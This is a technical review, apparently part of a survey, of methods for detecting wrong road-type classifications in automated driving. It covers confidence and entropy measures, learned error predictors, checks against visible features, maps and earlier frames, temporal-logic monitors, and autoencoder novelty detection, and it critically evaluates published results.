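| Classes | Number of classes | F1 score (per cent) | AUROC on familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface, wet or dry | 6 | 90.8 | 0.82 |
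| Surface, four wetness levels | 12 | 61.6 | 0.75 |
| Snow cover | 3 | 97.2 | 0.72 |
| Surface, wetness and snow | 15 | 70.9 | 0.77 |

The most accurate network has the weakest error detector. On snow cover, if one error and one correct output are picked at random, the error receives the higher confidence in about 28% of pairs. Cordes and Broszio note that fresh snow changes gradually into packed snow and that the two classes overlap in the network's feature space. Errors at such a boundary can lie close to a centroid and so receive high confidence. Road function has similar boundaries, for example where an arterial gradually comes to look like a motorway.

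The test design is stricter than in some of the road-type studies, because the researchers kept all images from one video sequence in the same set. But the range of conditions is narrow. They filmed the snow on eight days in one part of Finland, and all the fresh snow on a single day. They did not report how well ordinary softmax confidence detected the same errors, so the distance method's advantage over it is unknown. A stronger penalty during training improved the detection of unfamiliar images but worsened the detection of errors on familiar ones.

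*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) tests a classifier of road layout on a small autonomous racing car. The car drives between coloured cones, and the classifier assigns the track ahead to one of seven classes: straight, or an easy, medium or hard bend to the left or right. Bends of more than 60 degrees are classed as hard. The dataset has 919 ordinary images, 184 of them for testing, and 268 deliberately ambiguous images with randomly placed cones, fallen cones or confusing intersections.

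A random-set network classified 75.5 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 67.9 per cent for an ordinary network and 56.5 per cent for a Bayesian network, which represents uncertainty about its own weights. The random-set network can assign probability to a set of classes, such as "left-medium or left-hard", without dividing it between them. The software splits that probability equally only when calculating a probability for each class. If the set receives 0.6 and "left-hard" alone receives 0.4, the final probabilities are 0.3 for left-medium and 0.7 for left-hard.

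The random-set network's entropy was generally higher on the ambiguous images than on the ordinary ones. On the ordinary test images, entropy averaged 0.61 for correctly recognised straights, 2.45 for hard right bends misclassified as medium right bends, and 2.31 for hard right bends misclassified as easy left bends. These averages suggest that entropy could help detect errors, but Manchingal and colleagues do not report AUROC or the numbers of false alarms and missed errors. At 75.5 per cent accuracy, the network made only about 45 errors in the test set, and some of them had low entropy.

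The car drove at the requested speed when the entropy was below 2.2, at 90 per cent of that speed between 2.2 and 2.3, at 80 per cent up to 2.4 and at 60 per cent up to 2.6. At 2.6 or above, the software cut the throttle. These values only make sense if the entropy is in bits (calculated with base-2 logarithms), which gives a maximum of 2.81 for seven classes. The limits are lenient. The car would continue at the requested speed even if the classifier rated four kinds of bend equally likely, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. At the average entropy for a hard right bend mistaken for an easy left one, it would slow by only 20 per cent.

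On a normal lap, the car mostly kept to the requested speed for the first 35 seconds, then slowed at some of the later bends, occasionally almost to a stop. On a track with random and fallen cones, it slowed for much of the run. The experiment shows that a car can slow down in response to a classifier's uncertainty without waiting for a person. However, the researchers did not compare the slowdowns with the classifier's actual errors, so the experiment does not show that the car slowed when the class was wrong. A near-stop on a familiar track could well be a false alarm, and on a motorway it would be dangerous.

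### Models that learn to predict errors

A wrong output can appear more reliable than a correct one by both confidence and entropy. Suppose a classifier gives an urban road probabilities of 0.65 for motorway, 0.35 for urban road and 0 for rural road. It gives a rural road 0.60 for rural road and 0.20 for each of the other classes. The classifier is wrong about the urban road and right about the rural road, but its output for the urban road has higher confidence and lower entropy.

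*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Corbière, 2022) proposes a better target, the true-class probability, which is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, whatever class it outputs. It is 0.35 for the urban road and 0.60 for the rural one, so the error now has the lower value. If the true-class probability is above one half, the output must be right, because no other class can have a higher probability. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher probability, so the output must be wrong. With three classes, the output could be either right or wrong only for values between 0.33 and 0.50.

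The true-class probability is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. A car cannot compute it while driving, because the correct class is unknown. Corbière therefore trained a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate it. ConfidNet takes the features that the classifier has extracted from the image and outputs a value between 0 and 1. During training, when the labels are known, its loss is the squared difference between that value and the true-class probability. ConfidNet predicted errors better than established uncertainty measures in tests on standard image collections and on the segmentation of street scenes, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel, but none of these tests involved road types.

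The method needs examples of errors, and a good classifier makes few on its own training images. Corbière compared training ConfidNet on those images with training it on separate validation images, and suggested generating artificial errors as a next step. The shortage could be severe for road types. A network that is 99 per cent accurate on 5,740 training images, the size of Li and colleagues' road-function set, would make about 57 errors, perhaps none of them on images of the end of a motorway.

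Research on street-scene segmentation also compares learned detectors directly with entropy. In *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*, Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues predicted whether each region labelled by a network, such as a supposed pedestrian, overlapped at all with a real object of that class. Their detector combined average entropy across the region, the margin between the two highest probabilities and measures of the region's shape. Even with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, it achieved an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for average entropy alone.

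In a later test on German street videos, Rottmann and colleagues addressed the shortage of labels by using the output of a stronger segmentation network in place of human labels. A detector trained only on these substitutes reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.89 for one trained on human labels. A manufacturer might use a large model, too slow to run in the car, in the same way to find likely errors in recorded drives. A detector trained this way would probably miss any error that the large model also makes. A whole-image road type also has no region boundaries or shapes to measure, so some of the signals that produced the gain over entropy would be missing.

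*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) uses a much smaller detector, called a gatekeeper, that takes only the classifier's list of probabilities as input. The gatekeeper is a gradient-boosted model, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. It is trained to recognize which lists tend to accompany a wrong class. The gatekeeper and a second model that sorts errors by severity together add 0.1 milliseconds per image.

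They compared it with an alarm that sounds whenever confidence falls below its average. The table gives precision (the share of alarms that pointed to a real error) and recall (the share of errors caught). Recall follows from the published precision and F1 scores. All figures are percentages.

| Images | Gatekeeper: precision | Gatekeeper: errors caught | Low confidence: precision | Low confidence: errors caught |
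|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog breeds | 62 | 28 | 51 | 76 |
| Skin lesions | 67 | 39 | 45 | 72 |
| Prostate tissue | 49 | 10 | 48 | 54 |

The gatekeeper raises fewer false alarms but misses most of the errors. The researchers wanted high precision because their system changes the class automatically, so a false alarm could make a correct output wrong. But a stricter confidence threshold would probably also raise precision and catch fewer errors. The results do not establish that the gatekeeper separates errors from correct outputs better than plain confidence, because they include neither an AUROC nor a comparison at the same number of alarms. On prostate tissue, the gatekeeper barely improved precision and caught only one error in ten.

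When the gatekeeper finds an error, the severity model estimates whether it is serious, such as confusing a benign lesion with a malignant one. If so, the software switches to the most probable class in the opposite category. This reduced serious errors on skin lesions from 220 to 145. The whole improvement came from benign lesions classified as malignant, which fell from 153 to 75, while malignant lesions classified as benign rose from 67 to 70. A road-type system could similarly classify fewer motorways as streets but just as many streets as motorways.

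### Confident errors

The most dangerous errors for all of these detectors are those made with high confidence. A model that reads only probabilities cannot catch some of them. If an image of the street after a motorway produces the probabilities 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, and thousands of real motorway images produce the same probabilities, the gatekeeper must give them all the same score. ConfidNet has more information because it reads the classifier's image features, but it can only use differences that those features preserve. If the classifier has learned to ignore the distant traffic lights, the features may not include them.

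Vision-language models can give a plausible explanation for a wrong road type. In one failure that Zhang and colleagues published, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified a main road as a service road because it mistook a guardrail between opposite directions of traffic for the barrier between the main and service roads. In another, it classified a service road as a main road, citing an elevated highway and a large overhead sign that belonged to other roads. The explanations are fluent and mention objects that are in the picture, so they might make a remote worker more inclined to accept the wrong class.

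### Confidence when conditions change

Weather can reduce the accuracy of road-type classification considerably. *Dynamic loss balancing and sequential enhancement for road-safety assessment* (2022) lists three methods that reached 74 to 77 per cent accuracy on BDD100K's scene types under the usual test. In a test across weather conditions, they reached 71 to 72 per cent on cloudy images, 64 to 66 in rain and 61 to 62 in snow. If a classifier's average confidence stayed at 76 per cent in snow, it would be about 14 points too high. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it is not known whether confidence stayed that high.

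Not every change in conditions lowers accuracy much. When *WILDS* (2020) tested object recognition on BDD100K images taken at a different time of day, accuracy was 90 per cent, compared with 87 per cent on familiar images. A change of location lowered accuracy by only one point.

Diet and colleagues measured the accuracy and calibration of object classifiers they had trained on clean crops from BDD100K. They tested the classifiers under simulated fog and rain, and on what they call corner cases, such as concrete mixers and people sitting down. The table gives the results for ConvNeXt-Tiny, the most robust of their three network designs. Each cell shows accuracy in per cent, followed by the expected calibration error in percentage points.

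| Images | Single network | Ensemble of five | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 94.8 / 1.1 | 96.1 / 1.1 | 95.4 / 0.8 |
| Corner cases | 89.5 / 5.7 | 91.3 / 4.4 | 85.4 / 6.7 |
| Heavy fog | 83.0 / 3.3 | 84.2 / 2.4 | 81.6 / 3.5 |
| Heavy rain | 72.9 / 3.2 | 77.5 / 1.3 | 69.7 / 2.8 |

In heavy rain the ensemble was wrong more than a fifth of the time, yet its calibration error was only 1.3 points, so its confidence must have fallen almost as far as its accuracy. On corner cases it was much more accurate but less well calibrated, so its confidence was more reliable with degraded images than with unusual objects. For road-type classifiers, this would suggest trusting a low-confidence alarm more in the rain than at an unfamiliar kind of junction, although nobody appears to have tested that. Monte Carlo dropout gave mixed results, and on corner cases it was worse than the single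 network despite its 20 runs.

Temperature scaling is less reliable under such changes because engineers fit T to images from familiar conditions. *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) notes that the method is sensitive to the choice of validation images and works poorly when conditions shift. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) tested several corrections on small everyday photographs with added blur, noise and compression. Calibration error rose steadily as the damage worsened for every method, including the one the paper proposes. Ordinary temperature scaling often still helped, but much less on badly damaged images, especially noisy ones.

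Successfully correcting a classifier's confidence scores does not make its classifications more accurate. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a study of object detectors in which recalibration improved the confidence scores, but fog still made the detectors less precise in locating objects. The paper also notes that thresholds tuned on familiar images cannot guarantee any particular rate of missed objects once conditions change.

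A manufacturer can check whether its classifier is still calibrated after the cars are on the road. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) uses a control chart that accumulates evidence of a mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, and signals when the total passes a limit. The paper tests the chart on an image classifier that was trained without aircraft or birds and begins to receive them after 3,500 images. The chart requires the correct class of each image, which a moving car does not have. A manufacturer could obtain it later by comparing recorded outputs with a map. This would show whether a fleet's confidence scores had become unreliable, but too late to warn the driver at the time of an error.

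Combining detectors may catch more kinds of error. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) compared 16 detectors on images that were ambiguous, corrupted, invalid or altered to deceive a classifier. Some did particularly well on one kind, but none covered them all, and the study concludes that developers will need several different detectors. Its small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing made it possible to separate the causes of failure, but on a road several causes can occur at once, as when rain blurs a junction that is already hard to recognise.

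## Checking the predicted road type against visible features, maps and earlier frames

When a classifier is confidently wrong, its probabilities don't reveal the error, but an error detector can check the predicted road type against visible features, maps and earlier frames. Motorways rarely have pavements or traffic lights, a map may show that the motorway has ended, and a city street cannot become a motorway from one frame to the next. The detector catches an error only if this other evidence is right when the classifier is wrong, so its usefulness depends heavily on how independent the evidence is of the classifier.

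### Predicting a class and its features together

Karimi, Heidarshenas and Edmonson (2022), in *Providing Error Detection for Deep Learning Image Classifiers Using Self-Explainability*, trained one network to output both the class of a traffic sign and a set of simple visible features, such as "circle" or "red". A table lists the features that each class should have. If Ĉ is the predicted class, E(Ĉ) its list in the table and Ê the set of features that the network detects, the rule is:

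raise an alarm if Ê ≠ E(Ĉ).

The sign that closes a road to all vehicles is a red circle, so its feature list contains "circle" and "red". The alarm sounds if the network outputs this class without detecting red, or if it also detects a triangle. The feature outputs share every layer except the last with the class outputs, so they add only 0.007 per cent to the network's multiplications and 0.086 per cent to its memory, whereas adding a second network for comparison, as in an ensemble, doubles both.

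A feature can expose a confusion only if one of the two classes has it and the other does not. The picture of two cars appears on the "no passing" sign and also on the sign that ends the no-passing zone, so it cannot show that the network has mistaken one for the other. Karimi and colleagues turn this into a score. If G of the N classes have a feature, it can expose 2G(N − G) of the N(N − 1) possible confusions, and its importance is

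2G(N − G) / (N(N − 1)).

With four classes, a feature that two of them share can expose 8 of the 12 confusions, and a feature that only one class has can expose 6. If two features expose the same confusions, the second adds nothing. The researchers therefore measure how much each feature's list of confusions overlaps with the other features' lists, and divide the feature's importance by the average overlap.

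The score treats all confusions as equally likely and equally serious. For roads, engineers would do better to weight each confusion by its frequency and danger, so that a feature that distinguishes streets from motorways ranks above one that distinguishes rural roads from car parks.

The tests used images of German traffic signs from 43 classes, with small disturbances calculated to fool a network. At the strongest disturbance, the network misclassified 88 of every 100 images. The feature check caught 72 of these errors. Two ordinary networks that raised an alarm whenever they disagreed caught 77, and the two methods together caught 86. The feature check did less well at weaker disturbances. Averaged over three strengths, it caught 62 per cent of errors, compared with about 81 per cent for the two networks and 92 per cent for the combination. Five features (circle, triangle, black, the digit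 0 and red) worked as well in the combination as all twelve.

These percentages are shares of errors caught and do not count false alarms, so a program that raised an alarm on every image would score 100 per cent. The altered images also gave few opportunities for false alarms, since only 12 in 100 outputs were correct at the strongest disturbance. In ordinary driving nearly all outputs are correct, and because the rule requires an exact match, one misread feature is enough to trigger a false alarm. If a network reads each of five features correctly 99 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it misreads at least one in 4.9 per cent of images. At five images a second, that would produce a false alarm about every four seconds.

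### From traffic signs to roads

The following example, which applies the method to roads, is hypothetical and untested. Suppose the network outputs "motorway" with a confidence of 0.97 but also detects a pavement and traffic lights. The list for "motorway" contains neither, so the alarm sounds despite the high confidence.

A camera can usually see all the features of a traffic sign at once, but only some of the features of a road. A city street has no traffic lights between junctions, and parked lorries can hide the pavement, so an exact-match rule would raise an alarm on many ordinary streets. A rule for roads would have to distinguish features that a class must have, may have and must not have. Even that rule could raise false alarms on a motorway, where the camera can see the pavement of a street beyond the barrier or temporary lights at roadworks.

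The network may also detect a contradicting feature too late. After the end-of-motorway sign in the running example, only the distant lights contradict "motorway". If the network first detects the lights from 250 metres, the car is 150 metres from the queue. Braking takes 75 metres, which leaves the driver 2.5 seconds to take over. If the network first detects them from 150 metres, the car is 50 metres from the queue and can no longer stop in time.

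Other road users may provide earlier evidence. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) proposes logic rules that use the collective behaviour of nearby vehicles to correct misread traffic lights and obstacles. Similar rules could treat vehicles crossing ahead as evidence against "motorway", even when the traffic lights are too small to detect.

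### Features that fail together with the class

Some roads of different classes have the same visible features. A rural dual carriageway with a central barrier and a wide shoulder can look exactly like a motorway, so a check based on those features will accept either class.

A check can also fail because the network misreads the features. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) sorted the errors of an image classifier in an analysis centred on trucks. In 14 cases the network extracted suitable features, such as wheels and a long metallic shape, and went wrong only in the final step of assigning a class. In 8 others the features were already wrong. A feature check is well suited to catching errors in the final step, but it catches errors that start with misread features only if those features happen not to fit the wrong class.

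There is good evidence that the features a network reports often fit a wrong class. *What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) used computer-generated birds in 50 classes, each with a unique combination of five parts. It withheld ten classes from training, although every part of those birds appeared in some other class. A network read the parts of each bird, and a program certified a class if it was the only one that fitted them. When a standard network read all the parts from the whole image, 93 per cent of the certified classes were wrong. This network read each part correctly 94 to 99 per cent of the time on familiar classes, but it read the tail correctly only 26 per cent of the time on the withheld ones. It often reported the part that usually accompanied the others in training, so the reported parts agreed with one another and with a familiar but wrong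 class.

The end of a motorway is a similar case because it has traffic lights as well as a barrier and a wide shoulder. Each feature is common in training images, but the three rarely appear together. A network that has learned to associate motorway barriers with the absence of traffic lights may fail to detect the lights, and the feature check then finds no error.

Ngo and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by cutting out each part of the bird and reading it separately. Only 0.4 per cent of the certified classes were then wrong, but the program certified just 52 per cent of the images. On real traffic signs, the same method lowered the share of wrong certificates from 99.8 per cent to 67 per cent, which is still too high for a useful warning system. Most of the remaining errors came from misread pictograms.

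The check also depends on how features are labelled in the training images. Karimi and colleagues derived the labels from the class, so every image of a "no passing" sign had the same list. A network can learn to reproduce these labels by recognising the class and outputting its list, and the features then provide no check on the class. For roads, such labelling would also put "traffic lights" on pictures of streets with no lights in view. When Ngo and colleagues labelled only the visible parts and ignored any that a separate program could not locate, wrong certificates fell from 93 to 60 per cent for the standard network and from 33 to 5.6 per cent for a set of networks that each read one part from the whole image.

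Careful labelling can make feature outputs much more trustworthy. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained several networks on 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes, then swapped feature detectors between them. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so the features meant nearly the same thing in every network. They then trained networks on simple coloured shapes and gave the feature labels less weight. These networks still classified almost perfectly, but their features matched the true labels no better than chance. High accuracy on road types would therefore be weak evidence that the "traffic lights" output can be trusted.

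In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) found that many feature detectors respond to unrelated parts of the image. Their masking test would be easy to apply to roads. An engineer could cover the barrier in a recorded image and check whether the output for traffic lights changes. If it does, the barrier and traffic light outputs are not independent evidence.

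### Checking the class against a map

A map does not depend on the camera, so it can still show the right road type when fog or a misleading view causes the classifier to err. Li, Metzner and Schwieger (2023), in *Driving Environment Inference from POI of Navigation Map*, describe how navigation maps store roads as links between junctions. A program matches a series of satellite positions to the best-fitting link, based on their distance from the road and how the roads connect. Li and colleagues also cite studies that infer the road type from a vehicle's speed. Speed would be a poor check on an automated car that sets its speed by the predicted road type, because after an error the car would drive at a speed that matches the wrong type.

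The detector raises an alarm if the car's position matches an urban road on the map but the classifier outputs "motorway". In the running example, it could raise the alarm at the sign, 300 metres from the queue, which leaves the driver 7.5 seconds to take over after allowing for braking. The map shows the end of the motorway in advance, so the car could ask the driver to take over earlier. A positioning error of 30 metres along the road would shift the alarm by only one second, but a sideways error of that size could place the car on a different road.

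Sideways errors are common where roads run close together. Bi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Driving with Context*, note that satellite positions can be wrong by tens of metres among tall buildings, and that some maps contain no road heights. They tested map matching in Sweden and France, and on 103 kilometres of roads in Shanghai, where elevated expressways run directly above ordinary streets. At each step, their program gives every nearby road a score:

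score = previous score × connection × distance × direction × lane markings × camera road type.

The "previous score" and "connection" factors favour roads that the car could have reached from its last position. For the camera factor, an object detector looks for traffic lights, pedestrians, zebra crossings, bridge piers and similar objects, and another program converts the detections into probabilities for ordinary road, expressway and tunnel. The table gives the percentage of positions matched to the correct road.

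| Evidence | Sweden and France | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Position, direction and connections | 97.6 | 75.4 |
| With lane markings | 98.2 | 83.0 |
| With camera road type | 98.0 | 90.4 |
| With both | 98.3 | 91.6 |

Even with a high-precision receiver, choosing the nearest road was correct only 78 per cent of the time in Shanghai.

Bi and colleagues use the camera's road type to correct the map match. Their results show that this road type can be very informative, but a match that already includes it cannot serve as an independent check on the classifier. If the camera wrongly indicates an expressway, the program may match the car to the elevated road, and the map will then give the same wrong road type. An error detector would instead need a match made without the camera's road type. In Shanghai, a match from position, direction and connections alone was wrong about a quarter of the time,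 so many alarms there would come from a wrong position. A manufacturer could avoid some of them by switching the check off wherever a road of another type lies within the range of the position error, but the driver would then have no check beside service roads, where it is most needed.

The map may be out of date. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls reliable detection of every local change an open problem, and cites a campus area under construction for which the researchers could not obtain an accurate map. If roadworks send motorway traffic through a town, the map match may stay on the motorway while the classifier correctly outputs "urban road". If builders have added a junction since the last map update, the map and the classifier may both be wrong without triggering an alarm. *RTMap* (2025) proposes that cars compare what they detect with a map built on earlier journeys,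 so they can find altered lanes and construction zones as they drive. Detectors of unfamiliar roads can also look for roadworks directly in camera images.

A disagreement between the map and the classifier does not show which one is wrong. The car can respond safely by assuming the road type that calls for more caution, though this can make it drive too slowly when the map is wrong.

### Checking the class against earlier frames

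The road type usually stays the same across many images. *Dynamic loss balancing and sequential enhancement for road-safety assessment* divides roads into ten-metre segments and notes that the type of area and the carriageway tend to stay the same from one segment to the next, while an intersection may occupy only one. A car travelling at 30 metres per second crosses a segment in a third of a second, so a camera taking five images a second captures it in only one or two. A program that smooths out brief changes would therefore suit the type of area but could remove a correctly detected intersection.

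The simplest form of smoothing is a majority vote. If the program outputs the most frequent class of the last five images, a single error disappears. When the road really changes, the new class needs three of the five images for a majority, so the vote delays the change in output by 0.4 seconds, or 12 metres. With 25 images the delay is 2.4 seconds, or 72 metres, which is almost the whole braking distance. Designers choose how long to wait when they set the alarm threshold.

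A vote across successive images cannot remove an error that persists. At the end of the motorway, the classifier outputs "motorway" in image after image, so the vote gives the same wrong class. A detector that flags sudden changes could do harm, because it would raise an alarm when the classifier switched to the correct class.

*RoadSceneBench* (2025) scores smoothness and plausibility separately when it trains models to describe road scenes, because a smooth sequence can still be impossible on the actual road. The sequence 3, 2, 2, for example, is smoother than 3, 1, 3 but not necessarily plausible. One way to include plausibility is Bi and colleagues' connection factor, which is 1 for a road directly connected to the previous one and 0.0001 for a jump that traffic rules do not allow.

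Suppose there is no ramp nearby and the odds are 19 to 1 that the car is on an elevated expressway rather than the street below. Suppose also that each new camera image gives "ordinary road" a probability of 0.8 and "expressway" 0.2, while the other factors favour neither. Each image then divides the odds by four, to 4.75, then 1.2, then 0.3. If the car is on the expressway, the program keeps its correct answer through one or two misclassified images but changes it at the third. If the car was on the street all along, the program needs the same three images to correct its answer.

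Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, tested a monitor for a driving model that gives a reason in words for its next manoeuvre and also plans a path. The monitor raises an alarm when the reason and the path do not match. Requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58 to 88 per cent, but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88 to 60 per cent. The added delay was negligible because planning steps are a tenth of a second apart.

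That study also shows how much a consistency check depends on its reference. Of 150 stated reasons, 50 were unreliable, mostly because they relied on something the camera images did not support. Yu and colleagues removed these by hand before testing the monitor, which would not be possible in a moving car. The remaining 100 cases included nine unsafe paths, and two of those matched the stated manoeuvre, so even a perfect check for mismatches would have missed them.

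### Rules that must hold over time

Engineers can combine features and timing in an explicit rule. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, present a monitor called FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), which has no connection with the EU project of the same name. They write safety rules in signal temporal logic, a notation for how measured values may change over time. One of their examples is

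always: (distance < 30 m and object = pedestrian) → within 0.1 s: confidence > 0.8.

Software translates each rule into a small program that checks the outputs of a neural network. In one experiment, the rule required a pedestrian detector to keep its confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of images while a pedestrian was within 30 metres ahead. The program used less than 0.1 per cent of the detector's processing time.

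Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary and 100 difficult scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA, the difficult ones including rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. In 31 of the difficult scenarios, the detector failed without any internal sign of trouble. The monitor FAME caught 29 of these failures. In one of them, low sun made a pedestrian vanish from the detector's output for 12 images, and FAME reacted because the pedestrian had not left the area. FAME raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenarios.

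With so few runs, the true rates could be quite different. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 29 out of 31 is 79 to 99 per cent. For false alarms, Yang and Wang give an interval of 0 to 3.6 per cent of runs. If each run represented one minute of driving, the upper limit would mean about two false alarms an hour. Lowering that limit to one run in 1,000 would take about 3,700 runs without a false alarm. Yang and Wang also adjusted the rule's thresholds on both ordinary and difficult drives, so the results are too favourable if they used the same runs for the final test.

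Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure when the detector broke the same rule that the monitor checks. The 29 detections therefore show mainly that the monitor can apply its rule, not how many dangerous errors of other kinds it would catch. More runs with the same definition of failure would not fill this gap. Both missed failures illustrate it, because the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the rule covered only objects labelled as pedestrians.

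A similar rule for roads might forbid the class "motorway" once the network has detected traffic lights in 90 per cent of the camera images from the past second. If the network never detects the lights, the rule stays satisfied while the car approaches the queue, much as happened with the statue. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, argue that such rules need additional learned programs to turn images into the quantities used in the rules, and that these programs are often brittle. They propose applying the rules directly to a network's internal values.

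Another approach allows for errors in those quantities. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) estimates from images how close a rule is to being broken, then adds a safety margin based on how wrong its estimates were on a separate set of recordings. On real driving data from Waymo, the errors stayed within the margin as often as the method guarantees. This guarantee normally holds only for drives similar to the recordings, and a drive on a motorway that ends in an unusual junction may not be similar enough.

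Another advantage of rules is that people can read them. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) found that a monitor built from readable rules performed about as well as less transparent monitors. It also warned that needless alarms lead to frequent driver takeovers. FAME reports in plain English which rule the network has broken. For a wrong road type, the message could be "traffic lights detected on a motorway", which would give an engineer or a remote worker something specific to check in the image.

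## Recognising unfamiliar roads and obscured cameras

Checks against features, maps and rules cover only the road types that engineers listed in advance. A car may reach an unlisted type of road, such as a toll plaza or a border crossing, or dirt or glare may obscure its camera. A novelty detector can raise an alarm in these cases because it measures how much an image differs from the training images, regardless of which class the network outputs.

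### Why the classifier always gives an answer

Because softmax probabilities always add up to one, a classifier that knows only motorways, rural roads and urban roads must assign a toll plaza to one of them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020) warn that the softmax can give unfamiliar images high confidence. One reason is that the last layer computes each raw score as a weighted sum of the image's features. If every feature in an unusual image is three times as large, the scores also triple, ignoring constant terms. Scores of 2.0 for motorway, 1.0 for rural road and 0.1 for urban road would then become 6.0, 3.0 and 0.3, and the confidence in "motorway" would rise from 0.66 to 0.95.

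An extra class called "other" would need training images, and nobody can collect images of every road the designers failed to think of. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) instead proposes a supervisor, a separate program that rejects the classifier's answer when the image does not resemble the training data. Researchers have built numerical measures of this resemblance in two main ways.

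### Measuring novelty by rebuilding the image

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020) presented SelfOracle, an early detector for driving networks, in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The list is too short to record every pixel, so the autoencoder can rebuild an image well only if the image follows the patterns of the training images. Engineers train it only on images of normal driving. If those images show only motorways, it should rebuild a narrow city street badly.

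The rebuilding error is the average squared difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image x′:

d(x, x′) = (1/WHC) × the sum of (x − x′)² over all pixels and colours,

where W and H are the image's width and height in pixels and C is the number of colour channels. If three pixel values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 come back as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the squared differences are 0.01, 0 and 0.04, and the error is about 0.017. SelfOracle averages the errors of the last few images so that a single odd image does not set off an alarm.

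Engineers next choose ε, the share of normal images that may exceed the alarm threshold. They could read the threshold directly from the recorded errors, but very high errors are rare in normal driving, so a recording contains too few of them for a reliable estimate. Stocco and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve to the errors, the Gamma distribution, with the density

f(x) = β^α x^(α−1) e^(−βx) / Γ(α).

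Here α sets the shape of the curve, β sets its scale, and Γ is a standard function that makes the total probability equal one. The researchers chose this curve because they assume that the error at each pixel is normally distributed, and a sum of squares of such errors approximately follows a Gamma distribution. If F(x) is the share of normal images with an error of at most x, the threshold is

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε).

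For one autoencoder, the fit gave α = 15 and β = 392, so the average error is 15/392, or 0.038. The threshold is 0.056 if 5 per cent of normal images are allowed above it, and 0.065 if 1 per cent are.

Averaging the error over the whole image makes the method weak at detecting small but important objects. Suppose the traffic lights beyond the end of the motorway fill 0.2 per cent of the image and pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even if the autoencoder reconstructed each of those pixels as badly as possible, the image's error would rise by only 0.002. An image with an average error would need a rise of 0.027 to reach the stricter threshold.

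### SelfOracle in simulated bad weather

Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in a driving simulator from the online school Udacity. Three networks that steer from camera images each drove on three tracks at up to 30 miles per hour (48 km/h). They were trained on human driving in the simulator's default conditions. The tests also included darkness, rain, snow and fog, as well as darkness combined with rain, snow or fog. These added conditions intensified and faded over 60 seconds. The 72 runs produced 765 labelled collisions and departures from the road.

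An alarm counted as correct only if it came during a window of 30 images (about three seconds) that ended more than four seconds before the crash. The scoring skipped images recorded just after a crash, which is probably why it includes only 526 of these windows. The table compares the input check from an earlier system, DeepRoad, with SelfOracle's best-known version, which uses a variational autoencoder to compress each image into a probability distribution. Both used ε = 0.05.

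| | SelfOracle | DeepRoad |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted | 405 of 526 (77%) | 172 of 526 (33%) |
| False alarms, changed conditions | 1,027 of 8,649 windows (12%) | 1,246 of 12,897 windows (10%) |
| False alarms, familiar conditions | 4.6% of windows | 5.4% of windows |
| Alarms that were correct | 28% | 12% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Time per image | 3 ms | 45 ms |

SelfOracle predicted more than twice as many failures, but nearly three in four of its alarms were false. In changed conditions it would raise a false alarm roughly every 25 seconds. The stricter setting, ε = 0.01, cut false alarms in familiar conditions to 0.2 per cent of windows, or about one every 25 minutes, but SelfOracle then predicted only 56 per cent of the failures.

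Stocco and colleagues compared SelfOracle with their own version of DeepRoad, which they wrote from the published description because the original code was unavailable. They report that SelfOracle could predict failures up to six seconds ahead with little loss of performance. They caution that the tracks may explain this, because the weather changed gradually and the images were already strange long before the car crashed. At the end of a motorway the road can change within a few images, so the test provides little evidence of how early SelfOracle would raise the alarm there.

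Newer monitors use more information than the camera image. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) lists rebuilding error among older signals that can miss failures involving several parts of the driving software. Its monitor uses the outputs of perception, prediction, planning and control in Apollo, Baidu's driving system. With false alarms set at 5 per cent of safe images, it caught 15.2 percentage points more of the unsafe images than the best competing method in a highway simulation, and 23.8 points more in an urban one. Later studies have also compared SelfOracle with uncertainty methods for steering networks.

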